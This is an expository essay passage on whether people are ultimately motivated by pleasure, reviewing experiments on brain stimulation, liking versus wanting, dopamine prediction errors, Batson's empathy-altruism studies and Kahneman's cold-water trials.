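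The popular name "pleasure centres" went beyond the evidence, because a rat that presses a lever a thousand times may be enjoying the current or may just have an urge to press again. Peter Carruthers's unpublished draft *Liking versus Wanting* discusses a few human patients who could describe the experience. Doctors gave them a button that stimulated areas near the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the patients pressed it almost continually. Researchers at first announced that they had found the pleasure centre. On later readings of the same cases, the patients showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly felt a strong urge to press again.

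### Trading discomfort for money, warmth and fun

The physiologist Michel Cabanac, of Laval University in Quebec, used experiments to argue that pleasure is a common currency. He started from the fact that the same stimulus can please or displease people depending on what their bodies need. In 1971 he reported that people found a sweet solution less pleasant after swallowing glucose syrup, unless they had been dieting for a long time. Similarly, a cool bath is pleasant when someone is overheated but unpleasant when they are already chilled.

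Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that people settle conflicts between needs such as hunger, warmth and rest by maximising pleasure.

In *Money versus pain* (1986), Cabanac paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall with no seat under them, which makes the thighs hurt. In five of the six sessions the pay was 0.2, 0.5, 1.25, 3.125 or 7.8125 francs for every 20 seconds, and in the other it was a lump sum. The men began to report pain after about 15 seconds, and their ratings rose steadily. The time they held out rose in proportion to the logarithm of the pay. Each rate was 2.5 times the one before, so each step up added about the same amount of time, although the last step raised the pay by over 15 times as many francs as the first.

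The men therefore traded pain against money in an orderly way. But Cabanac inferred how much the money was worth to them from how long they held out, so its worth can't also explain why they held out that long. The result supports some kind of trade-off, but it doesn't show that pleasure is the common measure by which the men compared pain and money.

*The place of Behavior in Physiology* describes an earlier experiment in which Cabanac and Jacques LeBlanc had people trade off tiredness against cold. People walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour in a climate chamber. In some sessions the experimenters set the temperature and the walkers chose the slope, and in others the experimenters set the slope and the walkers chose the temperature. After an hour, walkers had reached the same combinations either way, with steeper slopes in colder rooms. These choices limited the rise in their heart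 rate and body temperature. The walkers may have been choosing the least unpleasant combination, but a mechanism that regulated body temperature without any feeling could produce the same pattern.

Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes an experiment that comes closer to a real test. Cabanac asked people to rate the pleasure of a video game and, separately, the unpleasantness of a room as he cooled it. They then played the game in the cooling room. Suppose a player had rated the game at 40 and the room at −10 when cool, −25 when cold and −45 when very cold. The sums are 30, 15 and −5, so if leaving the room counts as 0, the player should stop somewhere between cold and very cold. Cabanac said that players did stop as soon as the displeasure outweighed the pleasure.

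This explanation isn't circular, because the ratings came from separate sessions, and it would have failed if people had kept playing long after the sum turned negative. Cabanac concluded that pleasure lets people make "any, and I mean any, decision". That is a very broad conclusion to draw from experiments with games and cold rooms, where mostly comfort was at stake.

### Pleasure ratings in ethics and arithmetic

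In *Pleasure in decision-making situations* (2002), Cabanac, Guillaume and colleagues tried to extend the idea to decisions that seem to have little to do with comfort. In one experiment, 12 people read about 50 everyday situations, with four possible actions in each. For example, someone who finds a wallet could leave it in the street, hand it in, hand it in without the money, or keep it. Participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant it felt to read about each action, and later chose one action in each situation. They chose the action they had rated highest far more often than the 25% expected by chance, and chose the lowest-rated one in fewer than 2% of the situations.

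People may enjoy reading about an action because they already think it right. To check this, the researchers asked participants to pick the most ethical action in 20 of the situations, then looked at cases where they had chosen something unethical. In 64% of those cases, participants had rated the unethical choice most pleasant. This makes it less likely that approval of the ethical option explains the whole link between pleasure and choice. But people can also find the thought of an action pleasant because they already want to do it. And in about a third of these cases, participants chose something other than the most pleasant option. Unless the ratings were inaccurate, this doesn't fit the claim that pleasure determines every decision.

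Another 12 people rated the pleasure they took in the logic of 50 short mathematical problems, each with four proposed answers, and then picked the answers they thought correct. On average, their picks matched their highest ratings about 60% of the time, compared with about 34% expected by chance once ties are counted. Their wrong picks also tended to match their highest ratings. However, someone who believes an answer is right will probably find it more pleasing, even if it is wrong, so the belief could cause both the pleasure and the pick.

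In *Dynamics of pleasure–displeasure at the limit of exercise tolerance*, Hartman, Ekkekakis and colleagues asked 15 cyclists to ride at a hard pace until they gave up, once with plenty of stored carbohydrate and once with little. The cyclists rated how they felt every minute. Their ratings fell faster when they were short of fuel, and the rate of decline was closely related to how long they lasted. They may have stopped because riding had become too unpleasant, or the lack of fuel may have both made them feel bad and made them stop.

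Cabanac's sums also rely on Troland's assumption that pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale. Becker and colleagues report that psychologists still disagree about this, and that some treat the two as dimensions that can vary separately.

### Rats that add sugar to current

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, used brain stimulation to test whether rats compare different kinds of reward on one scale. A rat could touch one spout to get a burst of current in its hypothalamus, or another to get sugar solution through a tube in its mouth. The solution drained out of its stomach, so the rat never became full. The amount of sugar stayed the same while the number of electrical pulses in each burst varied.

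When sugar wasn't available, one rat worked for bursts of 34 or 38 pulses of electrical current. When sugar was available, the rat chose it over those bursts, but switched back to the current when the bursts were stronger. If the rat had followed a simple rule, such as taking the current whenever it exceeded some fixed strength, the sugar would have made no difference.

Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, also tested whether rats could add the two rewards together. They paired the sugar with a 43-pulse burst of stimulation, which one rat found as attractive as the sugar, and offered the pair against a burst on its own. The rat had given up sugar alone for a burst of 48 pulses, but it gave up the pair only for a burst of 68.

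Shizgal and Conover compared combining sugar and current to weighing. A pan balance can add a neutron to an electron because both have mass, but a voltmeter can't because a neutron has no charge. Similarly, sugar and current must share some property if a rat can add them. The number of pulses isn't a measure of that property, though. If value were proportional to pulses, adding a 43-pulse burst should have raised the balancing strength by 43, but it rose by 20. Either value grows faster than the number of pulses, or the two rewards together are worth less than the sum of their values.

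They also found the stage at which bodily needs affect value. When they closed the drain so that sugar solution collected in the stomach, one rat lost its preference for the current paired with sugar within half an hour. Two others came to prefer the current alone to the same current with sugar, so sugar now had a negative value for them. The current kept about the same value. A shortage of sodium likewise raised the value of salty water but not of the current. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain first adjusts each taste for the body's needs, then converts the result into a single value it can compare with others. The current acts at the later stage, so it bypasses the adjustment.

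This is stronger evidence than Cabanac's for a valuation account, because the experimenters varied one reward in small steps and predicted the effect of adding another. But it is weaker evidence for a hedonic account. In a later chapter with the same main title, *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal held that people can experience the evaluative signal as pleasure, but that it can guide what they do without being conscious.

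### Liking without wanting, and the reverse

Kent Berridge found a way to study an animal's pleasure through its facial reactions to taste, rather than how hard it works for a reward. Rats and human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge uses these reactions to measure *liking*, the pleasure of getting a reward. He measures *wanting*, the pull of a reward, by how readily an animal approaches it, works for it or consumes it.

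Rats' facial reactions change with hunger and fullness, as people's ratings of pleasure do, which supports using the reactions to measure pleasure. But rats still make them after surgeons have disconnected most of the forebrain, so licking its lips does not prove that a rat consciously feels pleasure.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system, seems to affect wanting but not liking. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum would starve surrounded by food, yet their faces showed as much liking as before when sugar was put in their mouths. Mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine active in the brain learn faster and work harder for sweet rewards, but don't show more liking for them. These results are evidence against the idea that Olds's rats were working for pleasure carried by dopamine, because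 losing dopamine should then reduce liking as well as wanting.

Liking depends more on the brain's own opioids, acting in small areas that Berridge calls hedonic hot-spots. Stimulating opioid receptors there makes rats show stronger signs of liking sugar. Damage to one hot-spot, in a region called the ventral pallidum, makes them react to sugar with disgust. In nearby cold-spots, the same kind of stimulation reduces liking.

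*Liking versus Wanting* describes experiments in which stimulating a liking area makes food more enjoyable without making animals eat more. But according to Becker and colleagues, opioid stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, increases both the pleasure of sugar and the motivation to get it, perhaps because opioids release dopamine. It seems easier to increase wanting without liking than liking without wanting. A hedonist would expect more pleasure to produce more motivation, but would not expect motivation to rise while pleasure stayed the same.

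Wanting a reward and liking it usually go together in ordinary life. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that they are normally two aspects of one system, which makes animals seek the goals their genes specify. On his account, people want the foods they rate as pleasant, unless habit has taken over. Berridge's experiments are compatible with this as a description of normal behaviour, but they count against the stronger claim that wanting and liking are the same state.

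### What a prediction error measures

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the simplest case,

*δ* = *r* − *V*,

where *r* is the reward received, *V* is the reward expected and *δ* is the error. Rolls gives the example of juice that is worth 1 and arrives half the time, so that its expected value is 0.5. If the juice comes, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it doesn't, the error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

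An animal can improve its expectations by adding a fraction of the prediction error to the old value. If the fraction is one fifth, an expected value of 0.5 becomes 0.6 after a reward of 1 and 0.4 after no reward.

News about a future reward can also produce an error. To include this, we add any change in what the animal expects:

*δ* = *r* + *V*(after) − *V*(before).

Suppose an animal has learned that a light, which comes on without warning, signals that juice may follow. The errors are then as follows.

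| Event | Juice always follows the light | Juice follows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells in monkeys at first fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, the cells fired at the signal that predicted the juice, did not respond to the expected juice, and fired less than usual if it failed to come.

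The error differs from the value of the juice. Juice that always follows the light is worth 1 when it arrives, but the error is then 0. An animal choosing between the two lights should pick the reliable one, because it offers 1 instead of an average of 0.5, even though only the unreliable light leads to a positive error when the juice arrives. So the animal must compare expected values to choose, and the errors help it learn those values.

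Pleasure is different from reward prediction error, since people enjoy a favourite meal that tastes exactly as they expected. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised this objection to Schroeder's theory, and added that dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and some of them to unpleasant events such as pain. Some neuroscientists now doubt that dopamine signals value at all.

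### A repellent cue becomes attractive

Prediction errors could still explain wanting if an animal wanted things in proportion to the reward it had learned to expect. Berridge (2023) argues that desire usually matches expected reward but can differ from it completely.

One of his main examples is an experiment that he and Mike Robinson published in 2013. Rats learned that whenever a certain lever slid out of the wall, water about three times as salty as the sea would squirt into their mouths, and they soon backed away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that caused a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again.

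Suppose the rats had learned to give the lever a value of −1. By the formula above, they could change that value only after a new error, and they had received no new salt to produce one, so the simple theory predicts that they would have kept away. Berridge proposes that the brain works out how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the present state of its body.

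A more elaborate theory of learning could also explain the result. If the rats remembered what followed the lever, and their brains could work out from the sodium shortage that salt would now be good, they could have predicted the change without having tasted it. Troland's version of hedonism would still face a difficulty, because every previous squirt had been nasty, so past pleasure could not have attracted the rats to the lever.

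Berridge also discusses animals that want something they have good reason to expect will hurt. In a 2020 experiment, he and his colleagues used a laser to stimulate part of the amygdala whenever rats touched a rod that gave them an electric shock. The rats kept returning to touch the rod. It is hard to argue that they expected to enjoy the shock, but the experiment does not rule out that the laser attracted them by making the rod pleasant to approach.

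### Drugs, music and addiction

Researchers can ask people how they feel, but the answers depend on memory and on what people will admit. In 2020 Sebastian Korb and colleagues gave 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. The volunteers then squeezed a handle to earn food or a gentle touch while the researchers recorded their facial muscle activity. Both drugs reduced how hard people squeezed. Only the opioid blocker reduced facial signs of pleasure when people received rewards they liked. This fits Berridge's results in rats, but neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

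Music is harder to fit into his account. In a 2019 experiment led by Laura Ferreri, 27 people listened to music in three sessions, one after taking a drug that raises dopamine, one after a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and one after a placebo. Raising dopamine increased both their enjoyment of the music and their motivation to hear it, and blocking the receptors reduced both.

Dopamine therefore seems to affect at least one kind of human pleasure. Much of the enjoyment of music may come from anticipating what will happen next, so dopamine could be increasing wanting while people listen. If so, this wanting is itself enjoyable, which would favour hedonism. The finding doesn't undermine the experiments with sugar, but it makes it risky to generalise from rats' facial reactions to all human pleasures.

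Addiction provides the best-known human examples of wanting without liking. Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system increasingly sensitive to drugs and to cues associated with them. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* applies this idea to gamblers. Cues also have a weaker effect outside addiction. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* cites experiments in which people saw reminders of sweets or cigarettes and then consumed more, even though they had already eaten or smoked as much as they wanted.

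In *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers describes addicts who plan carefully to get a drug even though they expect no pleasure from it and see nothing good about taking it. He argues that habit can't fully explain this. Someone who usually injects a drug may be satisfied with snorting it if that is the only option, so they want the drug, not just the familiar routine. His milder example is playing another round of solitaire when he is bored with the game and would be happy to go back to work.

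A hedonist can say that addicts are seeking relief from a painful craving. Carruthers admits that addicts may expect relief, but suggests that the distress comes from being unable to get the drug. In that case the goal comes before the distress, as desire comes before pleasure in Butler's argument. The hedonist's explanation works for addicts who take a drug to end an unpleasant feeling that began before the urge, but not for someone who feels no distress until a reminder of the drug produces the urge.

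### Could wanting be a pleasure?

The facial reactions Berridge studies occur when something is already in the mouth. The essay *Pleasure and Desire* separates this present enjoyment from *anticipatory* pleasure, which is directed at the future, and argues that desire should be explained in terms of pleasure. On this view, a rat whose dopamine is blocked may still enjoy sugar on its tongue but no longer be pleased by the prospect of it, in which case it has lost a kind of pleasure. The experiments would then refute the claim that animals are moved by how good a reward tastes, but not Schlick's view that people are moved by the pleasure they feel now at a prospect. Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, goes further and proposes that feeling is the only form of value that drives action.

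Some results support this reply. In 1989 Berridge and Jay Schulkin gave rats a taste they had learned to associate with salt. When the rats were short of sodium, their facial reactions showed more liking for this taste, even without any salt in it. The lever in the later experiment may have become pleasant in the same way. In Korb's study, the dopamine blocker reduced people's effort and also made their facial expressions more negative while they waited for a reward.

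Other evidence counts against the hedonist's claim. The patients who kept pressing a button to stimulate their brains reported an urge without pleasure, and addicts sometimes describe craving the same way. Berridge and Robinson allow that wanting may be pleasant, unpleasant or unconscious. If hedonists appealed to unnoticed pleasures in every such case, their claim would be unfalsifiable.

To test whether wanting can act without pleasure, researchers could give people a drug that raises dopamine and show them a cue for a reward. Before anyone received the reward, the researchers would record people's ratings of pleasure at the cue and their facial muscle movements, then measure how hard they worked. The researchers would have to decide in advance which signs would count as pleasure. If people worked harder without any increase in those signs, that would be strong evidence that wanting can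 act without pleasure. If effort and pleasure at the cue always rose together, a further experiment would have to change the pleasure by other means, such as an opioid blocker, to find out whether it was causing the effort.

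## Do people help in order to feel better? Experiments from 1981

Hedonists explain helping by the pleasure or relief it brings the helper. Since about 1980, psychologists have tested this explanation more thoroughly than almost any other claim about ultimate desires. Most of their experiments involve *empathic concern*, which the psychologist Daniel Batson defines in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need". People who feel it are more likely to help. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that they help because it gives them an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare.

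Hedonists can explain the extra helping in at least three other ways. People may want to end their own distress at seeing someone suffer, to lift the sad mood that empathy puts them in, or to enjoy the other person's relief.

Helping usually brings these benefits together, so we can't tell which one a person wanted just from the fact that they helped. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, use a story about two colleagues to explain how to find out. Suzie is suddenly attentive to Frank, who could afford to take her to a concert. At lunchtime she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now infer that she wanted the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him. Similarly, an experimenter can let people have a hedonic benefit without helping. If they then stop helping, the benefit was probably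 their goal.

### Leaving, or taking the shocks

If people help only to end their own distress, they should leave instead whenever leaving is easier. Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 women students. Each watched a recording of an actor, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, who was receiving electric shocks while doing a task. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

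The researchers told some observers that if they refused, they could leave, and told others that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, they showed each observer a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the observer's own or very different. The table gives the percentage who offered to take the shocks.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
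|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the low-empathy observers left if they could, as the hedonist would expect. If the high-empathy observers had also wanted only to end their own distress, they too should have helped less when they could leave. But 10 out of 11 of those who could leave offered to take the shocks. The groups were very small, and the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. But Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in several later experiments, including some with a different person in need.

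They found an exception when they told observers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". High-empathy observers then also helped less when they could leave. Batson had expected this, because a desire to help can be weaker than a desire to avoid pain. The result is therefore compatible with altruism but isn't evidence for it.

Hedonists can reply that leaving the room may not end the observer's distress. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues point out that nobody expects to stop worrying about their mother by leaving her in grave distress. If high-empathy observers expected to keep thinking about Elaine, helping was their only way to feel better, so hedonists would also predict that they would help whether or not they could leave. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this reply in 2009 by varying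 how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was associated with more helping even when people thought this would be fairly easy.

### Repairing a sad mood

A hedonist can also say that people help to cheer themselves up. If so, sad people should lose their reason to help when they believe that nothing can change their mood. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984), in *Mood influences on helping*, put people in a happy, neutral or sad mood and gave them a placebo. They led half of each group to believe that the drug temporarily prevented ordinary events from changing their mood.

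Sadness increased helping only among people who thought their mood could change. Happiness increased helping about equally whether or not people thought this. The sad people therefore seem to have helped in order to feel better, while the happy people were not helping in order to preserve their good mood.

This result is a success for a hedonic explanation, because sad people could have helped just as much when they thought their mood was fixed. But the researchers made people sad without making them feel empathy for the person they could help.

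In 1987 Robert Cialdini and colleagues extended the idea to empathy. They found that trying to imagine how a suffering person feels also makes people sadder, and that people with high empathy helped less if they believed a drug would keep their mood from changing. Batson and Shaw object that the procedure may have distracted participants from the person in need. They prefer to tell participants that they will soon have an enjoyable experience whether or not they help. If people with high empathy help only to improve their mood, they should help no more than anyone else under these conditions.

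Mark Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed support for the mood explanation, but admitted the evidence was weak. In 1989 Batson and colleagues ran two similar studies, in which participants could take electric shocks for another student or give time to a young woman who was supporting her brother and sister after their parents' deaths. High-empathy participants helped more than low-empathy ones even when they expected their mood to improve anyway. Batson and Shaw concluded that the mood explanation of empathic helping was "probably wrong", but allowed that they might be wrong themselves. Sad people may well help to cheer themselves up, even if people who feel empathy have another motive.

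### Enjoying the other person's relief

In 1989 Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's joy when things improve. If so, empathy should make no difference to helping when people know they won't learn the outcome, because they can't expect to share that joy.

In their own experiment, empathy increased helping whether or not people expected to hear what happened, which seemed to contradict their explanation. But a check showed that one of their manipulations had failed, so they regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress the participants reported. After this regrouping, empathy increased helping only among those who expected news. Batson and Shaw doubted that the measure used to regroup participants was valid and thought the explanation needed more testing.

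Batson and colleagues ran three such tests in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, participants could help a young woman, and only some expected to hear whether she had improved. The results again fitted the altruistic explanation better. In the other two, participants could not help, but could choose to hear either a second interview with a person in need or an interview with someone else. The researchers told them the person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having improved by then. People looking for joy should choose the second interview most often at 80% and least often at 20%. High-empathy participants chose it more often than low-empathy ones, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of improvement.

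A hedonist could say that these people wanted to end their suspense, which even bad news can do. The first experiment also can't rule out present pleasure at the thought of the other person's relief as a motive. That pleasure doesn't depend on receiving news, and it is central to Carruthers's account of altruism.

People might also help because they want to feel proud of being the one who helped. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without them. In a 1988 study, Batson and colleagues told participants that they would have a chance to save someone from electric shocks without giving anything up themselves. Some later learned that they would not get the chance, and some learned that the shocks had been cancelled anyway.

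High-empathy participants' moods improved more when the other person escaped the shocks than when that person didn't, whether or not the participants had helped. So they don't seem to have cared much about being the rescuer. They may still have wanted shared joy, since they could enjoy the other person's escape however it came about. Butler would also have predicted the improvement in mood, because on his view they were pleased to get something they already wanted.

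### Guilt and combined motives

Perhaps the students who took Elaine's shocks expected to feel guilty if they left. A good excuse should reduce this guilt, so a hedonist who explains their helping by guilt would predict that people with an excuse help less. Batson and colleagues provided excuses in three further studies in 1988.

In one experiment, a form asking for volunteers showed that either five or two of the seven students asked earlier had agreed to help. It is easier to refuse without guilt if most others have refused. Low-empathy students helped less when only two had agreed, but high-empathy students helped at a high rate in both cases.

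In another study, participants could offer to take someone's shocks, but they had to pass a test first. The researchers told some of them that most students passed and others that most failed. People who want only to avoid guilt can volunteer for the hard test, make little effort and blame its difficulty when they fail. Low-empathy participants did worse when they thought the test was hard, while high-empathy participants did better. This is some of the best evidence against the guilt explanation, because the high-empathy group tried harder when they had an excuse for failing.

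People might instead help because they fear what others will think of them. In 1986, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet, then offered them a chance to spend time with her. Empathy increased helping even in a condition where sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody would find out about a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though, that an all-knowing God would still know. Participants who expected God to punish them for ignoring someone they felt sorry for would have had a selfish reason to help even in secret, and Batson's experiments did not test for this.

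A more general problem is that people may help for several hedonic reasons at once. Suppose taking the shocks would reduce Anna's pleasure by 4 units, but she would gain 5 from ending her distress, 5 from avoiding guilt and 5 from sharing the other person's joy. If an experimenter removes any one of these benefits, the other two still add up to 10, which outweighs the 4 she loses, so she helps every time. Each hedonic explanation then fails its own test, even though Anna cares only about her own pleasure.

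This reply can be tested too. In a large group, some people would gain less than Anna or mind the shocks more, so losing one benefit should be enough to stop them from helping. Fewer people should therefore help, even if most still do. An experiment with 11 people in a group could easily miss this drop. A larger experiment could also remove several benefits at once.

Sober and Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), accepted that Batson had refuted some simple forms of egoism but thought that experiments of this kind could not settle the matter. When researchers rule out one benefit to the helper, an egoist can suggest another. But each new suggestion can be used to make new predictions if it names a specific benefit. Hedonism becomes unfalsifiable only if its supporters refuse to say which pleasure motivates the helper or how an experimenter could remove it.

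### Replications and other motives

Most of these studies had few participants, and many psychology findings from that period have not held up. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues registered their plan in advance, tested the link between empathy and helping with 680 people online, and found clear support for it. This strengthens the first step in Batson's argument, but hedonists never denied that empathy leads to helping. They disagree with Batson about why it does.

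In earlier studies, researchers often tried to raise empathy by asking participants to imagine how someone felt, and compared them with participants told to stay objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, McAuliffe and colleagues also found that telling people to stay objective reduces empathy, while asking them to imagine someone's feelings may do little. The "high-empathy" participants in those studies may therefore have been reacting as they would have without instructions. This doesn't affect the first Elaine experiment, which varied similarity instead.

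Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, argued that people help because they feel at one with the person in need, and that empathy itself has no effect. They measured oneness by asking participants to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. Batson and colleagues criticised the methods and found an effect of empathy in two new experiments. In any case, someone who picks two overlapping circles does not believe that Elaine's body is their own, and feeling close to her doesn't make their own pleasure their goal in helping.

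Doris, Stich and colleagues concluded in the 2025 revision of their encyclopedia entry that Batson had made a strong case against many egoistic explanations but had not proved that altruism exists. People might help because they have an ultimate desire to follow a moral principle or a social norm, a possibility Batson's experiments were not designed to rule out. The distinction between altruism and acting on principle matters less for hedonism, because neither is an ultimate desire for pleasure or relief. If Anna visits her friend only because she thinks friends ought to, and would do so even if she expected no pleasure or relief, her motive is neither altruistic nor hedonistic.

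Some helping may also come without any ultimate desire, from instinct or from habits formed by past rewards, as in Troland's theory. Like Sidgwick, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz accept that a desire for other people's welfare can be altruistic even if its origin is selfish, and they include desires learned through rewards.

### Would evolution produce hedonistic parents?

Sober and Wilson thought the experiments were inconclusive, so they turned to natural selection. They asked what kind of desire would most reliably make parents look after their children, since parents who do so usually leave more descendants.

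A purely hedonistic parent notices a child is in trouble, feels bad, believes helping will end the bad feeling, and so helps. A parent who wants the child to be well for its own sake can go straight from noticing the trouble to helping. The hedonistic route has an extra step that can fail, for example if the parent does not feel bad enough or finds another way to feel better.

Suppose parents notice 95 of every 100 occasions when a child needs help, and the hedonistic motive works on nine-tenths of those. A hedonistic parent then helps on about 86 occasions (95 × 0.9 = 85.5). A parent with a direct desire helps on all 95 if that desire never fails.

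Assuming that a direct desire never fails may be unfair. If it also works only nine-tenths of the time, it is no better than the hedonistic motive, but a parent could have both. If the two motives fail independently, both fail on only one occasion in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so this parent helps on about 94 occasions (95 × 0.99). Sober and Wilson therefore thought that selection would favour parents with both kinds of ultimate desire over pure hedonists.

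They also argued that evolution could easily have produced the direct desire. Hedonistic parents must already be able to form desires and have beliefs about how their children are doing. Wanting the children to do well for their own sake requires no new mental abilities and should use little or no extra energy.

This argument is about parents and children, but Elaine was a stranger. Batson suggests that concern for strangers may be an extension of the parental instinct. In a study he describes in his National Humanities Center essay, students felt more empathy for a child, a dog or a puppy in need than for another student, although the student was more like them.

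Stich objected in 2007 that the extra step in the hedonistic route need not be unreliable. Sober and Wilson seem to assume that parents learn from experience that helping their children makes them feel better, and that parents could stop believing this if the evidence changed. But some psychologists think the mind contains innate beliefs, or states much like beliefs, that ordinary reasoning can't alter. Natural selection could have given parents a fixed belief that helping their children is the way to avoid feeling bad. A hedonistic parent might then help as reliably as an altruistic one.

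Schulz replied in 2011 that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion, and that the rest don't justify abandoning the evolutionary argument. Stich describes how evolution could have made reliable hedonists, but Sober and Wilson need to show only that it was less likely to do so. In a 2018 book, Schulz added that it is more efficient for parents to want their children to be well for their own sake, because they don't have to work out each time how helping would affect their own pleasure. Stich and Schulz are now co-authors of the encyclopedia entry, and in a note on this dispute they cite both papers without saying who was right.

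Neither side can easily estimate how likely each kind of mind was to evolve. Stich's hedonistic parents would also be hard to detect in an experiment, because Batson's method depends on convincing people that they can feel better without helping. If no evidence could convince a parent of this, the parent would help in every condition, just as an altruist would.

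## Do people choose what feels best? Experiments from 1993

Batson tested hedonism by trying to find out what people want when they help others. Another way to test it is to measure how each option feels and see whether people choose the one that feels best. Edgeworth had imagined an instrument for measuring feelings continuously. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues measured feelings with dials and rating scales.

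Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, argued that economists had neglected the difference between experienced utility, the pleasure and pain that concerned Bentham, and decision utility, which they infer from choices. Most economists ignored experienced utility because they thought that nobody could measure feelings and that rational people who want pleasure would choose what feels best anyway.

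To show how decision utility and experienced utility can differ, they imagined a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

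The authors compared pleasure with temperature. How warm a limb feels is as private as how much it hurts, but researchers can study it because different people's ratings change with the stimulus in similar ways. Both scales also have a recognisable neutral point, "neither hot nor cold" or "neither pleasant nor unpleasant".

### Adding up the moments

Let *u*(*t*) be how good an experience feels at time *t*, with negative numbers for unpleasantness. In the simplest version of their theory, the total utility of an episode that lasts from 0 to *T* is

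*U* = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*.

Suppose Anna enjoys two hours of her visit at 4 units an hour, spends another hour distressed at −3, and then has a neutral half-hour on the bus. Her total is the area under Jevons's curve, (2 × 4) + (1 × −3) + (½ × 0) = 5. The order of the parts does not change the total.

Kahneman and his co-authors derived a more general rule from three conditions:

1. Adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
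2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The third condition looks doubtful, because people may enjoy an afternoon of reading more after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. The authors answered that the ratings for the afternoon should already include any effect of the morning.

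These conditions allow researchers to convert each rating into a value before adding, and the conversion can change which episode counts as worse. If we add the ratings for each minute, ten minutes of pain rated 8 total 80 and 25 minutes of pain rated 4 total 100, so the longer episode is worse. But if pain rated 8 is three times as bad as pain rated 4, we should count it as 12, and the totals become 120 and 100, which makes the shorter episode worse.

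If one episode contains all the pain of another and then some more, the longer one must be worse under any version of the rule, whatever conversion it uses. Kahneman had already used this fact to design an experiment.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. After both trials, each student chose which one to repeat.

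Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the longer trial. If they had been trying to minimise their pain, and had judged it correctly, none would have. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

The first group had used a dial to show their discomfort throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 students, discomfort fell clearly in the last half-minute of the longer trial, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average. If it fell steadily, those 30 seconds added (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 × 30, or about 194 units, to their total discomfort. Yet 17 of these 21 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11, who had felt little or no improvement.

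Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant. Most knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The relief of taking the hand out can't explain the preference for the long trial, since the relief was stronger after the short one. When Kahneman and Carol Varey asked people to compare descriptions of a short and a long trial directly, nearly all picked the short one.

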